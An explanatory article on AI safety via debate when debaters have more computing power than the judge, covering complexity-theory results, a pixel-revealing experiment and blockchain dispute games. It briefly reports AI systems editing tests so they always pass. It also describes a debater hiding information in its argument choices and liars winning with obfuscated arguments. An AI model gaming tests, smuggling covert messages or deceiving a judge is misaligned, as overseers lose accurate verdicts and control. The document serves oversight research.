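# Debate with unequal computing power: can a weaker judge referee debaters who rely on stronger AI?

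## The debate game and who has more computing power than whom

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model and could not have answered the question alone, then picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities have since developed it using complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes.

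### Why anyone wants a weaker judge

Much of AI training relies on rewards. The system produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When a program can do the scoring, as with a numerical answer or a machine-checkable proof, the system's ability hardly matters. Other work has no such program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The brief is open-ended, the agent makes many judgement calls, and some requirements are unstated, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to score the result, and wrong scores do damage. AI systems in slightly misconfigured coding environments have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass,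 and in some cases the systems also became dishonest on tasks unrelated to code.

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, calls this the scalable oversight problem, which is how to reward the intended behaviour correctly when people cannot efficiently judge it. The only candidates for a stronger judge are AI systems, which have the same problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a comparatively small amount of human feedback has to cover increasingly complex models. A judge can therefore be weaker because they are less able or because they have too little time. A lawyer might be able to check every clause of a machine-written contract, for example, but not have the hours to do so for each training example.

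### The rules of the game

The simplest version, from Irving and colleagues, has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises the chance of winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

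Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debate has followed one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without comparing the beaches or the weather. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because each debater had every reason to pick the strongest reply available, and it is poor evidence if the debaters weren't skilled enough to find that reply.

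Narrowing a dispute to a single point matters more when the object under debate is large. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system that submits a large change to a program and a second system that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without reading the rest.

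In training, copies of the same model can play both sides, and the verdict determines the reward. After training, developers can stop at rule 2 and take the answer. The rules allow both debaters to defend the truth, and ideally both would. But experimenters and theorists usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, because if the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best way to play.

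### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder for a debater than exposing the other side's lies. They treat this as an empirical matter and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they also hope that best play is honest, that training can find something close to best play, and that the resulting systems are about as strong as systems trained without any safety measure.

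The claim can be read as one about rhetoric, which raises the concern that a judge may miss a good rebuttal and stick with a false statement that sounded right from the start. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate moved human judges toward the truth despite their prior beliefs, but gave weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings.

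The claim is also about computing power, because a debater has to find a rebuttal before stating it. Writing a thousand-page proof with one false lemma may take little computing power, while finding that lemma may take more than the honest debater has. In that case even a flawless judge is no help, because the judge never hears the rebuttal that would have been convincing. The claim therefore compares the computing power needed to construct a lie that survives the debate with the computing power needed to find its flaw.

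Exposing a lie sometimes takes very little computing power. The slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, include a debater who claims to be able to reverse the hash function that Bitcoin relies on, which is easy to compute and supposedly infeasible to undo. The opponent does not need to understand the method, only to supply a list of test inputs. The judge runs the code on them, the code fails, and the debater who made the claim loses. Other lies may take more computing power to expose.

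The 2018 analysis avoided this issue by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, an acknowledged simplification. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the honest strategy in that framework may have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps.

### Polynomial time, and human judgement as a black box

Complexity theorists call an algorithm polynomial-time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. By convention, they treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as infeasible. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The convention is crude, since *n*⁵⁰ is also polynomial, but it separates a judge who can check something from one who never could. In the original theory, the judge runs in polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited computing power, which lets debate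 settle a very large class of problems called PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead track three quantities separately: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of questions that the judge puts to human judgement.

Those questions go to the judgement oracle, a function that takes a short question, written as a string of bits, and returns yes or no in a single step. Everyone may query it, but nobody can see how it produces its answers. In a noisier version, each answer is random with fixed odds, much as two human raters might answer the same question differently. During training, a debater's query corresponds to the model predicting what a person would say, while the judge's query corresponds to asking an actual person and is therefore more expensive.

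Debate uses two debaters because of the black box. Classical theorems show how a weak verifier can check one powerful, untrusted prover, but they need the whole computation in explicit mathematical form. The main theorems are false when the computation contains a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore efficient checking by making two provers compete. Because the black box represents human judgement, "correct" in these proofs means correct according to human judgement. If people systematically get some type of question wrong, a debate can follow every rule and still reproduce the error.

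### What a guarantee looks like

Let Alice argue "yes" and Bob "no". Two guarantees matter, and each protects a different debater.

- Completeness says that if the right answer is yes, Alice can win against any opponent. *Example: the contract really has no loophole, and no objection of Bob's can make an honest Alice lose.*
- Soundness says that if the right answer is no, Alice can be beaten, however she argues. *Example: the contract does have a loophole, and Bob has a way to make Alice lose.*

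When a debate involves chance, theorists choose two numbers, *c* above one half and *s* below it. An honest Alice must win with probability at least *c* when the answer is yes, and an honest Bob must keep her chance of winning to at most *s* when it is no. If *c* is 2/3 and *s* is 1/3, a majority vote over 101 independent debates reduces the chance of a wrong result to below one in a thousand. Either guarantee is of little use alone. For example, a judge who always says no meets the second guarantee perfectly but rejects every correct yes.

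Both guarantees cover only the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) construct a debater who passes on information about an unrelated matter by choosing among several winning ways to argue. Small biases in these choices do not affect the outcome of the debate, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for what each debater can count on:

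- The value of a zero-sum game is the average payoff that one player can secure whatever the other does, when both play as well as possible. *Example: a win pays 1 and a loss −1, and the most an honest Alice can guarantee is to win 80% of debates, so the game is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her.*
- In a Nash equilibrium neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Example: both debaters name Alaska and argue for it as well as they can, and neither would win more often by switching to Bali.*
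- In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower plays the best reply to it. *Example: Alice settles on a way of arguing, and Bob then trains against exactly that.*
- A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. *Example: Bob has one routine for checking claims that serves him best against every Alice, including those he has never met.*

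The last two differ in whether Bob's strategy can depend on Alice's. A Stackelberg guarantee can be that for every Alice there is some Bob who beats her, while a dominant strategy is a single Bob who beats every Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their work on prover-estimator debate, accept the weaker guarantee because they construct Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which they can only do once Alice's strategy is fixed. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are a much better target in practice because training toward them is more stable and more tractable. That seems right, since if Bob's success depends on which Alice he faces, any change in Alice can undo it.

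### Four inequalities

"The debaters are stronger" can describe at least four different situations, and they do not have the same consequences.

Debate is meant for cases where the debaters are stronger than the judge, so a protocol that needed an equally strong judge would be pointless. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and reports an encouraging result for debate on TruthfulQA, a question-answering test. The judge did better as its general ability rose, while more capable debaters did no better at their side of the game. But a judge may still be too weak for debate to help. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate corrects a judge's biases if the judge's ability is above some threshold and magnifies them if it is below. The paper offers this only as an intuition and does not establish where the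 threshold lies.

Debate could fail if the dishonest debater is stronger than the honest one. Irving and colleagues say that the debaters need roughly matched strength, because a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Their remedy is self-play, where both sides run on the same network. Even then, the honest debater may have the harder task. A liar with no advantage in computing power can win with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. The strictest way to rule this out is the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, in which an honest debater with limited computing power must win against opponents with unlimited computing power.

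One role in a debate may need more computing power than the other, and the honest debater may be given either role. In prover-estimator debate, one player (the prover) breaks a claim into subclaims and the other (the estimator) assigns probabilities to them. AISI notes that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor. If developers can supply the extra, the only drawback is that the debate takes more computing power to run. Otherwise, an honest estimator has too little, and the harm is the same as if the dishonest debater had been stronger from the start.

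Finally, when people debate with AI systems that find or write their moves, an assistant may be stronger than the person it helps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* that there are 2ⁿ possible statements of *n* bits, with *n* in the hundreds or thousands, so no player can go through them all. They give the player a best-response oracle, a black box that returns the best move against the opponent's past play, and remark that oracles are a natural model of access to AI agents. Good assistants on both sides could help two people debate at a level neither would reach alone. But two equally able people are badly mismatched if one has the better assistant, and a person may submit arguments that they cannot check themselves.

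### Two senses of a fair protocol

A "fair" debate protocol can mean one that gives both players equal chances. Irving and colleagues care about this kind of fairness in turn order, since speaking first might help or hurt. They suggest simultaneous statements, playing each question twice with the order swapped, or compensation points like those the second player gets in the board game Go.

The other sense is that the protocol favours whoever defends the truth, which is the purpose of debate. If the honest debater and the liar each won half the time, the game would treat them equally, but its verdicts would be no more reliable than coin flips.

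In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. Both used the same amount of search to choose their moves. The honest debater won on 87.4% of images when moving first and 90.4% when moving second, so honesty helped far more than turn order. When the liar no longer had to commit to a digit in advance, these figures fell to 67.4% and 81.5%. This change reduced the honest debater's advantage and made turn order matter much more, without giving either side more computing power.

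## Two all-powerful debaters before a limited judge

Irving and colleagues published the pixel experiment together with a theorem that most later work on debate starts from. The theorem assumes two debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake. If both debaters play optimally, the debate gives the right answer to any yes-or-no question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Even a program with only 300 bits of memory could step through about 10⁹⁰ states before it answers.

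### What each extra turn adds

Let *H* be the judge's procedure. It takes the question *q* and whatever the debaters have written, and returns yes or no. Irving and colleagues build up to the theorem by adding one statement at a time:

- With no statements, the judge computes *H*(*q*) and can settle only the questions that were easy to begin with. This is the class P.
- With one statement *x* from a single adviser, the answer is yes if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) return yes. The judge has to check a solution but no longer has to find it, as with a completed sudoku. This is the class NP.
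- With a statement *x* from Alice and a reply *y* from Bob, the answer is yes if Alice has an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) return yes for every *y*. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two turns are enough to find the best one, because Bob can beat any other opening by naming somewhere better.
- Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and reaches a higher class. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

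### A game of alternating choices

Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) illustrates the last case with a game about logical formulas. Take the statement "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* for which *z* equals *y* and at least one of *x* and *y* is true". Alice says that the statement is true and chooses the "there is" variables, *x* and *z*. Bob says that it is false and chooses the "for every" variable, *y*.

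Alice sets *x* to true. Bob picks a value for *y*, and Alice copies it into *z*. The judge puts the three values into the formula and sees that both conditions hold. Alice can win whatever Bob does, which is what it means for the statement to be true. If Alice had to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*, Bob would pick the opposite value and win, so the reordered statement is false.

With three variables, anyone could list all eight combinations. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰, but the judge still checks only the one the debaters produced.

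### Halving a long computation

It is less obvious that such games cover everything in PSPACE, including computations with 10⁹⁰ steps. The proof dates from 1981, when Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation*, studied machines whose steps alternate between "some branch must succeed" and "every branch must succeed". They showed that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feigenbaum restates their result as a contest between two unbounded players in front of a polynomial-time referee. In those terms, the argument runs as follows:

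1. A computation with *S* bits of memory has a limited number of possible states, roughly 2 to the power *S*. If it ever answers yes, it can do so within that many steps, because a longer run would repeat a state.
2. Alice claims that the computation gets from its starting state to a "yes" state in that time, and she writes down the state at the halfway point.
3. If her claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false as well. Bob picks a half to dispute.
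4. Alice writes down the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and so on.
5. After a number of rounds proportional to *S*, they disagree about a single step. The judge checks that step against the rules of the computation.

For the computation with 10⁹⁰ steps, about 300 rounds are enough. Alice writes out one state per round, so the whole transcript is around *S*² long, which a polynomial-time judge can read. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible debate, one line of play at a time, to find out who wins. Public debates of polynomial length therefore solve nothing beyond PSPACE.

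Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half for the next round. After *n* rounds the range contains one number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime, while the best known way to compute the total directly takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps.

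The method needs each step of a computation to have only one possible outcome. In a simulation that involves chance, a dishonest Alice could choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely improbable result. The theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, though Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game. They also call the complexity results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that a weak judge need not limit what debate can supervise, at least in principle.

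In the results so far, each debater sees everything the other writes. Feige and Kilian studied in 1997 what happens when the judge questions each debater privately. Gutoski and Watrous report in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (2004) that one private exchange with each debater is enough for PSPACE, and polynomially many are enough for EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Barnes and Christiano later found another way past PSPACE, a rule called cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit it with extending debate to NEXP. These results also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

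### One wrong entry in a million

A simpler claim shows what the debaters contribute. Suppose Alice says that every entry in a ledger is correct. Her claim splits into one claim that the first half of the ledger is correct and another that the second half is. Each of those claims splits in two again. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 claims about single entries. These are the leaves of the tree, and the original claim is true only if every leaf is true. At a minute per entry, a judge would need about two years of nonstop reading to get through the whole ledger.

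Suppose exactly one entry is wrong. Bob is all-powerful, so he knows which one. He picks the half of the ledger that contains it, then the quarter, and after 20 choices he reaches the entry itself. The judge checks it in one minute, and Alice loses. If the ledger has no errors, Bob loses whichever entry he picks.

The verdict depends entirely on that one leaf, which is why the theorem needs an error-free judge. A judge who would misread just one correct entry in the ledger is almost perfect on randomly chosen entries. But a dishonest Bob who knows which entry that is can lead the judge there every time and defeat a true claim.

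### Where the proof needs unlimited power

The proof moves from "there is a winning reply" to "the debater makes the winning reply". For a debater with unlimited computing power these are the same thing. For anyone else there is a search in between, and the proof relies on both debaters being able to complete it:

- Bob has to know which half is false. Nothing in Alice's claim tells him, so in general he has to examine what lies beneath each half.
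- Alice has to supply the midpoints. In the ledger this takes no effort, because the splits are mechanical. In a computation of 10⁹⁰ steps, she has to know the state after half of them.

Suppose only Alice, the liar, has unlimited power, and Bob has time to check 1,000 ledger entries before the debate. If he picks them at random, he finds the false one about once in a thousand debates. Otherwise he has to guess which part of the ledger to challenge, and one wrong guess leads to a part where everything Alice says is true. Bob would win every debate if he also had unlimited power, but here he loses 99.9% of them even though the judge makes no mistakes. He does even worse if his method of choosing entries is predictable, because Alice can work out where he will look and put the error somewhere else.

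Most of this damage doesn't depend on Alice's power, though. Slipping one wrong entry into a ledger is easy, and Bob would have the same trouble with a liar no stronger than himself, because the search is too large for him. For a claim that splits into *q* subclaims at each of *d* levels, Li and colleagues say that exploring the full tree takes time *q* to the power *d*, which here is 2²⁰.

The honest side fails differently when Bob is the liar. If the claim is true but concerns a very long computation, an honest Alice with limited power may have good reasons to be sure of the answer and still be unable to write down the computation's state at the halfway point. She then loses a debate she should have won. A weak Alice therefore breaks the completeness guarantee, whereas a weak Bob breaks the soundness guarantee.

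Bob doesn't always need to search for an error. Feigenbaum reports that the class of solvable problems remains PSPACE even if coin tosses replace Bob's choices. A random critic almost never finds the error in the ledger example, but these protocols make Alice restate her claim in an algebraic code in which a single error affects almost every position, so a random check is likely to find it. Such a code doesn't help once the computation contains human judgement as a black box.

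In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power "too-strong". Doubly-efficient debate was the first of the later protocols to drop this assumption for the honest debater, but it covers fewer problems.

### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues had no debaters that could out-think a person in natural language, so their 2018 experiment tested a different kind of advantage by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. The judge was a small neural network trained on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with four or six randomly chosen bright pixels shown per image. It stayed fixed during the debates. The debaters chose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. After the last pixel, the judge scored the two digits that the debaters had named, and the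 debater with the higher-scoring digit won.

The debaters chose each pixel using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries out many continuations, rather than a trained network. They ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge freely during the search, which made them close to ideal players of a small game. The scoring also helped the liar somewhat, because the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any of the lies succeeded.

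| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar stays uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The debate figures are averages over the two turn orders. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, an honest debater who moved first won only 51.0% of the time. Committing to a lie in advance matters because it reduces the number of arguments that the honest side has to answer, and a debate can be short for the same reason.

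Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. The best evidence against an 8 is often a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, which the honest debater could not reveal.

The team also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of a cat or a dog. The debaters could talk freely, but each could reveal only one pixel. Lying was extremely difficult in informal play. If a debater lied about a pixel's colour, the opponent could reveal that pixel and win, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounted to accepting it.

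The digit results are encouraging for debate because they show that evidence chosen by two opponents can help a judge much more than random evidence. But the experiment never varied how well one debater searched relative to the other, so it cannot show what happens when one searches better.

### Making the debaters more equal

Irving and colleagues saw a drawback in each of their remedies for turn order. Simultaneous statements may make the game noisier and harder to learn, and playing each question twice doubles the judge's reading. Compensation points need a judge who gives graded scores, and it isn't clear how to ask people for those.

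Another proposal, which goes further than turn order, would let each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the internal numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. The two debaters would then be close to one system arguing with itself. Irving and colleagues expect this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In the ledger example, Bob could use Alice's activations to find where she put the wrong entry if she knows where it is, but they wouldn't help if neither debater knows.

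They also considered using a fresh pair of debaters at every step, so that nobody has to defend a falsehood that an earlier debater introduced. The judge would then have to score each exchange separately, which can be much harder than naming an overall winner. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which move lost it. Their last suggestion was to give debaters a score between −1 and 1. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble on misleading moves, and a graded score would discourage gambles that lower the expected result.

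These ideas all seem useful for debaters of similar strength, but none of them lets a limited Bob search a million entries.

### How little the judge has to read

The original theorem lets the judge read a polynomial-length transcript, which may be far more than a person has time for. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how much of it the judge can skip. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript combined that the judge must read in a debate that the honest side can always win. The debaters may write as much as they like, and the judge can use the bits already read to choose which one to read next.

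For an input of *n* bits, with logarithms to base 2, the main bounds are:

- If the answer can depend on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log *n* bits. A judge who reads *k* bits can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions, and every input bit has to be within reach.
- If a circuit of *s* simple logic gates computes the answer, log *s* + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log *s* bits, then the output of that gate and its two inputs.
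- If the circuit has depth *d*, meaning that the longest path through it passes *d* gates, then *d* + 1 bits are enough. The debaters walk from the output back to one input bit, and the judge reads their choices and that bit.

The ledger nearly reaches the lower limit. If one bit records whether an entry is correct, the judge reads 21 bits, 20 for Bob's choices and one for the entry.

The central theorem applies the second method to the judge's own work. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. As a result, the judge reads only some multiple of log *n* bits instead of a polynomial number. The problems that debate can settle with so little reading are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input size.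 Letting the judge toss coins barely helps, because even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log *n* − 3 bits if the answer depends on the whole input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit input, for which they say around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is. That seems somewhat optimistic, because 20 is the lower limit, and the upper bound depends on the size of the judge's original procedure. If that procedure takes a trillion gates, the upper bound is 43, which is still very little to read.

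An earlier result sounds even stronger. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to follow a debate between two candidates. They proved that, with the right format, the voter can tell with near certainty who won by listening to a few randomly chosen fragments. For every problem in PSPACE, the voter needs to hear only a constant number of bits, however long the debate becomes. The two results are compatible because debate query complexity counts every bit of the question that the judge reads, while this result counts only the bits heard from the debate.

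In both cases the debaters do the work that the judge avoids. If the computation has a trillion gates, Alice has to write out a trillion values and Bob has to find a wrong one. Both papers assume that the debaters can do this however large the computation is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited.

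## Dispute games that referee disputed computations

A weak judge can already settle practical disputes between stronger parties about what a computer program outputs. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation of computation, in which a client with little computing power gives the same job to two or more servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. Their later article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a prototype that handled Windows programs on live cloud servers.

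### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose a program takes a trillion steps and two servers report different outputs. Both started from the same state, meaning the same contents of memory and registers. So there is some step before which their records agree and after which they differ. The referee, who plays the judge's part, finds that step by bisection, the same repeated halving as in the PSPACE proof:

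1. Each server runs the program and sends a hash of its final state, a short fingerprint that in practice no other state shares.
2. If the fingerprints differ, the referee asks both servers for the fingerprint of the state halfway through.
3. If those match, the search continues in the second half of the run, and otherwise in the first. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so 40 halvings leave a single step.
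4. The referee executes that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

The referee doesn't need to store the program's memory to do this. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how the servers build a Merkle tree by hashing each word of memory, then hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. To prove what a word contains, a server sends the word and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, or 30 hashes for a memory of a billion words. The referee's work therefore grows only with the logarithms of the program's length and memory size, while the servers' work grows with the length itself.

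In the million-entry ledger, a limited Bob lost because he could not search for the wrong entry. In a dispute game, the honest server has already run the program to get its answer, so it has a correct record of every step or can rerun the program to recover one. It can find the fault by comparing the two records, without understanding the lie, and each step has one correct result that anyone can compute.

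Within a single dispute, this makes a liar's extra computing power almost useless. A server a thousand times faster than its honest opponent still has to defend one wrong step. It can avoid this only by finding two states with the same fingerprint, which good hash functions make infeasible. But the honest server must be able to run the whole program, so the method doesn't work for the computation with 10⁹⁰ steps.

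### Losing to opponents who cannot win a match

The largest use of these games is on blockchains. Ethereum is a public blockchain whose participants all repeat every computation, which makes computing on it expensive. Systems called optimistic rollups run transactions elsewhere and post compressed transaction data and the claimed result to Ethereum. Ethereum doesn't repeat the computation, but if anyone objects to the result, a small program there referees the dispute. In the most open version, anyone can take part, and one attacker can pose as thousands of participants.

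Canetti and colleagues proposed two ways to handle many parties. In the first, the honest party fights every liar at once, so a thousand liars mean a thousand times the work, and it may run out of money or computing power. In the second, it fights them one after another, which may take years. A knockout tournament would be a compromise between the two, but an accomplice of the attacker can enter with the correct answer and then lose on purpose.

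The original protocol of Arbitrum, one of the main rollups, was open to a version of this attack. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker with *N* identities, one of which posts a false result while the others post the correct one. The others challenge the false result first and lose as slowly as the rules allow. The attacker can delay the outcome by about 2*N* challenge periods at a cost of *N* deposits. A challenge period is the time each side has on its clock, roughly a week, so ten deposits could cause a delay of about 20 weeks. Arbitrum responded by letting only a fixed list of known parties take part.

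Nehab and Teixeira fix this by making every party commit at the start to its whole history, using a Merkle tree built from the state after each step. The referee can then check every midpoint against that commitment. This makes the tournament safe, because an accomplice who has committed to the correct history can no longer misstate it, and anyone can step in to defend it. They tested it on a program of 10.2 billion instructions that calculated electricity bills for 100 households. One honest machine beat 300 dishonest ones, and a tournament of that size takes only nine rounds.

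### The price of a defence

Arbitrum's current protocol, BoLD, also makes parties commit to a whole history, but it runs all the disputes in parallel, so extra liars add no time. Arbitrum reports that BoLD has been live on Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova since 12 February 2025, though only Arbitrum One is open to everyone. An undisputed result becomes final after about seven days, and a dispute adds at most seven more.

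Running disputes in parallel brings back the danger of exhaustion, so BoLD requires deposits, which the honest side gets back and liars forfeit. Arbitrum's documentation on the economics of disputes lists deposits of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) to post a result, then 555 and 79 ether to dispute it at two finer levels of detail. At the October 2024 price, 3,600 ether was about $9 million. A dispute can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, too many to fingerprint one by one, so the parties first compare coarse histories and then refine only the stretch they disagree about.

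Every false claim at one level can force the honest side to place a deposit at the next. With 3 million ether, an attacker can post about 833 false results. The defender must deposit 555 ether to answer each one, or about 462,000 ether in total. Arbitrum estimates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar of defence. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ether. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* uses a ratio of 10, which puts the defence against a $1 billion attack at about $100 million. At a ratio of 6.46, it would be $155 million.

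Refunds don't remove the problem, because the honest side needs the money during the dispute. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* therefore limits the guarantee to disputes with at least one "non-resource-exhausted honest party". Someone also has to check the results, but false ones are rare and checking takes effort, so each participant is tempted to leave it to the others.

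A rival protocol makes the defence much cheaper but slower. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, sort the competing claims into small groups, so that the defender plays only a few matches at a time. They compare what a defender would need against an attacker who spends 3 million ether:

| Protocol | Deposit (ether) | Other funds needed (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
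| Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels (as deployed) | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, replies in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. If each claim requires a deposit of *B*, an attacker with *T* ether can make *T*/*B* false claims. If each one costs *P* to refute, the defender needs (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*, which is smallest when *B* is √(*TP*). With that deposit, defending one-level BoLD takes 2√(*TP*), or about 4,000 ether in this example, while the cost in Dave grows only with the logarithm of *T*. But in Dave a single false claim with a 3-ether deposit can delay the outcome by 1.75 days. If all users wanted their money out then, they would lose about 200 ether in interest. Both comparisons come from people with a protocol to defend, but they agree on the basic tradeoff between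 money and time.

Other designs reduce the defender's costs differently. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the honest party pays for later rounds with deposits won from earlier opponents, so it needs the same starting capital however many challengers there are. Shoup prefers to stop playing once there are about ten false claims and publish a cryptographic proof of the entire computation, which would cap the defender's costs at 1.8 ether at April 2025 prices.

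An attacker can also pay the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models this as a bidding game. The defender has a budget *D* and must get *N* moves into *T* blocks, and the attacker sees each bid before deciding whether to match it. The attacker can force a win exactly when its budget is at least (*T* − *N* + 1)/*N* times *D*. The defender does best by bidding *D*/*N* every time, since the attacker must then match that bid in *T* − *N* + 1 blocks to win.

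A week has 50,400 blocks of 12 seconds, and a BoLD dispute takes at most about 60 moves, so the attacker needs around 839 times the defender's budget. The same team estimates in an online summary of *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* that $12 million is enough to hold off an attacker with $10 billion. The long wait helps the poorer side because the attacker has to keep paying, while the defender only needs to get a move into a block occasionally.

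### Disputes about training a neural network

Training a neural network is harder to referee than running an ordinary program, because a single training step may involve many gigabytes of data and two honest machines can get different results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems for a client who gives the same training job to two companies.

If the finished models differ, the referee finds the first training step where the two runs diverge, and then the first operation within that step where they diverge, such as multiplying two matrices. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The companies don't have to save the model after every step. They can save 20 checkpoints, rerun only the disputed twentieth of the training, save 20 more checkpoints within it, and repeat until they reach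 the disputed step. The reruns add up to less than 6% of the original work. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the first 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes.

Two machines can run the same computation correctly and get different results, because computers round after each addition and the result therefore depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. If the machine adds the 1 to the first number before subtracting, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the hardware. Without a fix, the referee would sometimes rule that an honest company had lied.

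Verde fixes this with RepOps, a software library that enforces the same order of operations on all hardware. RepOps can still compute the entries of a matrix product in parallel, but it adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed sequence. This made training a 1-billion-parameter model take 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor. On the smaller T4, the overhead was 374%. Both overheads are small next to that of cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues put at no less than 10,000 times the computation itself.

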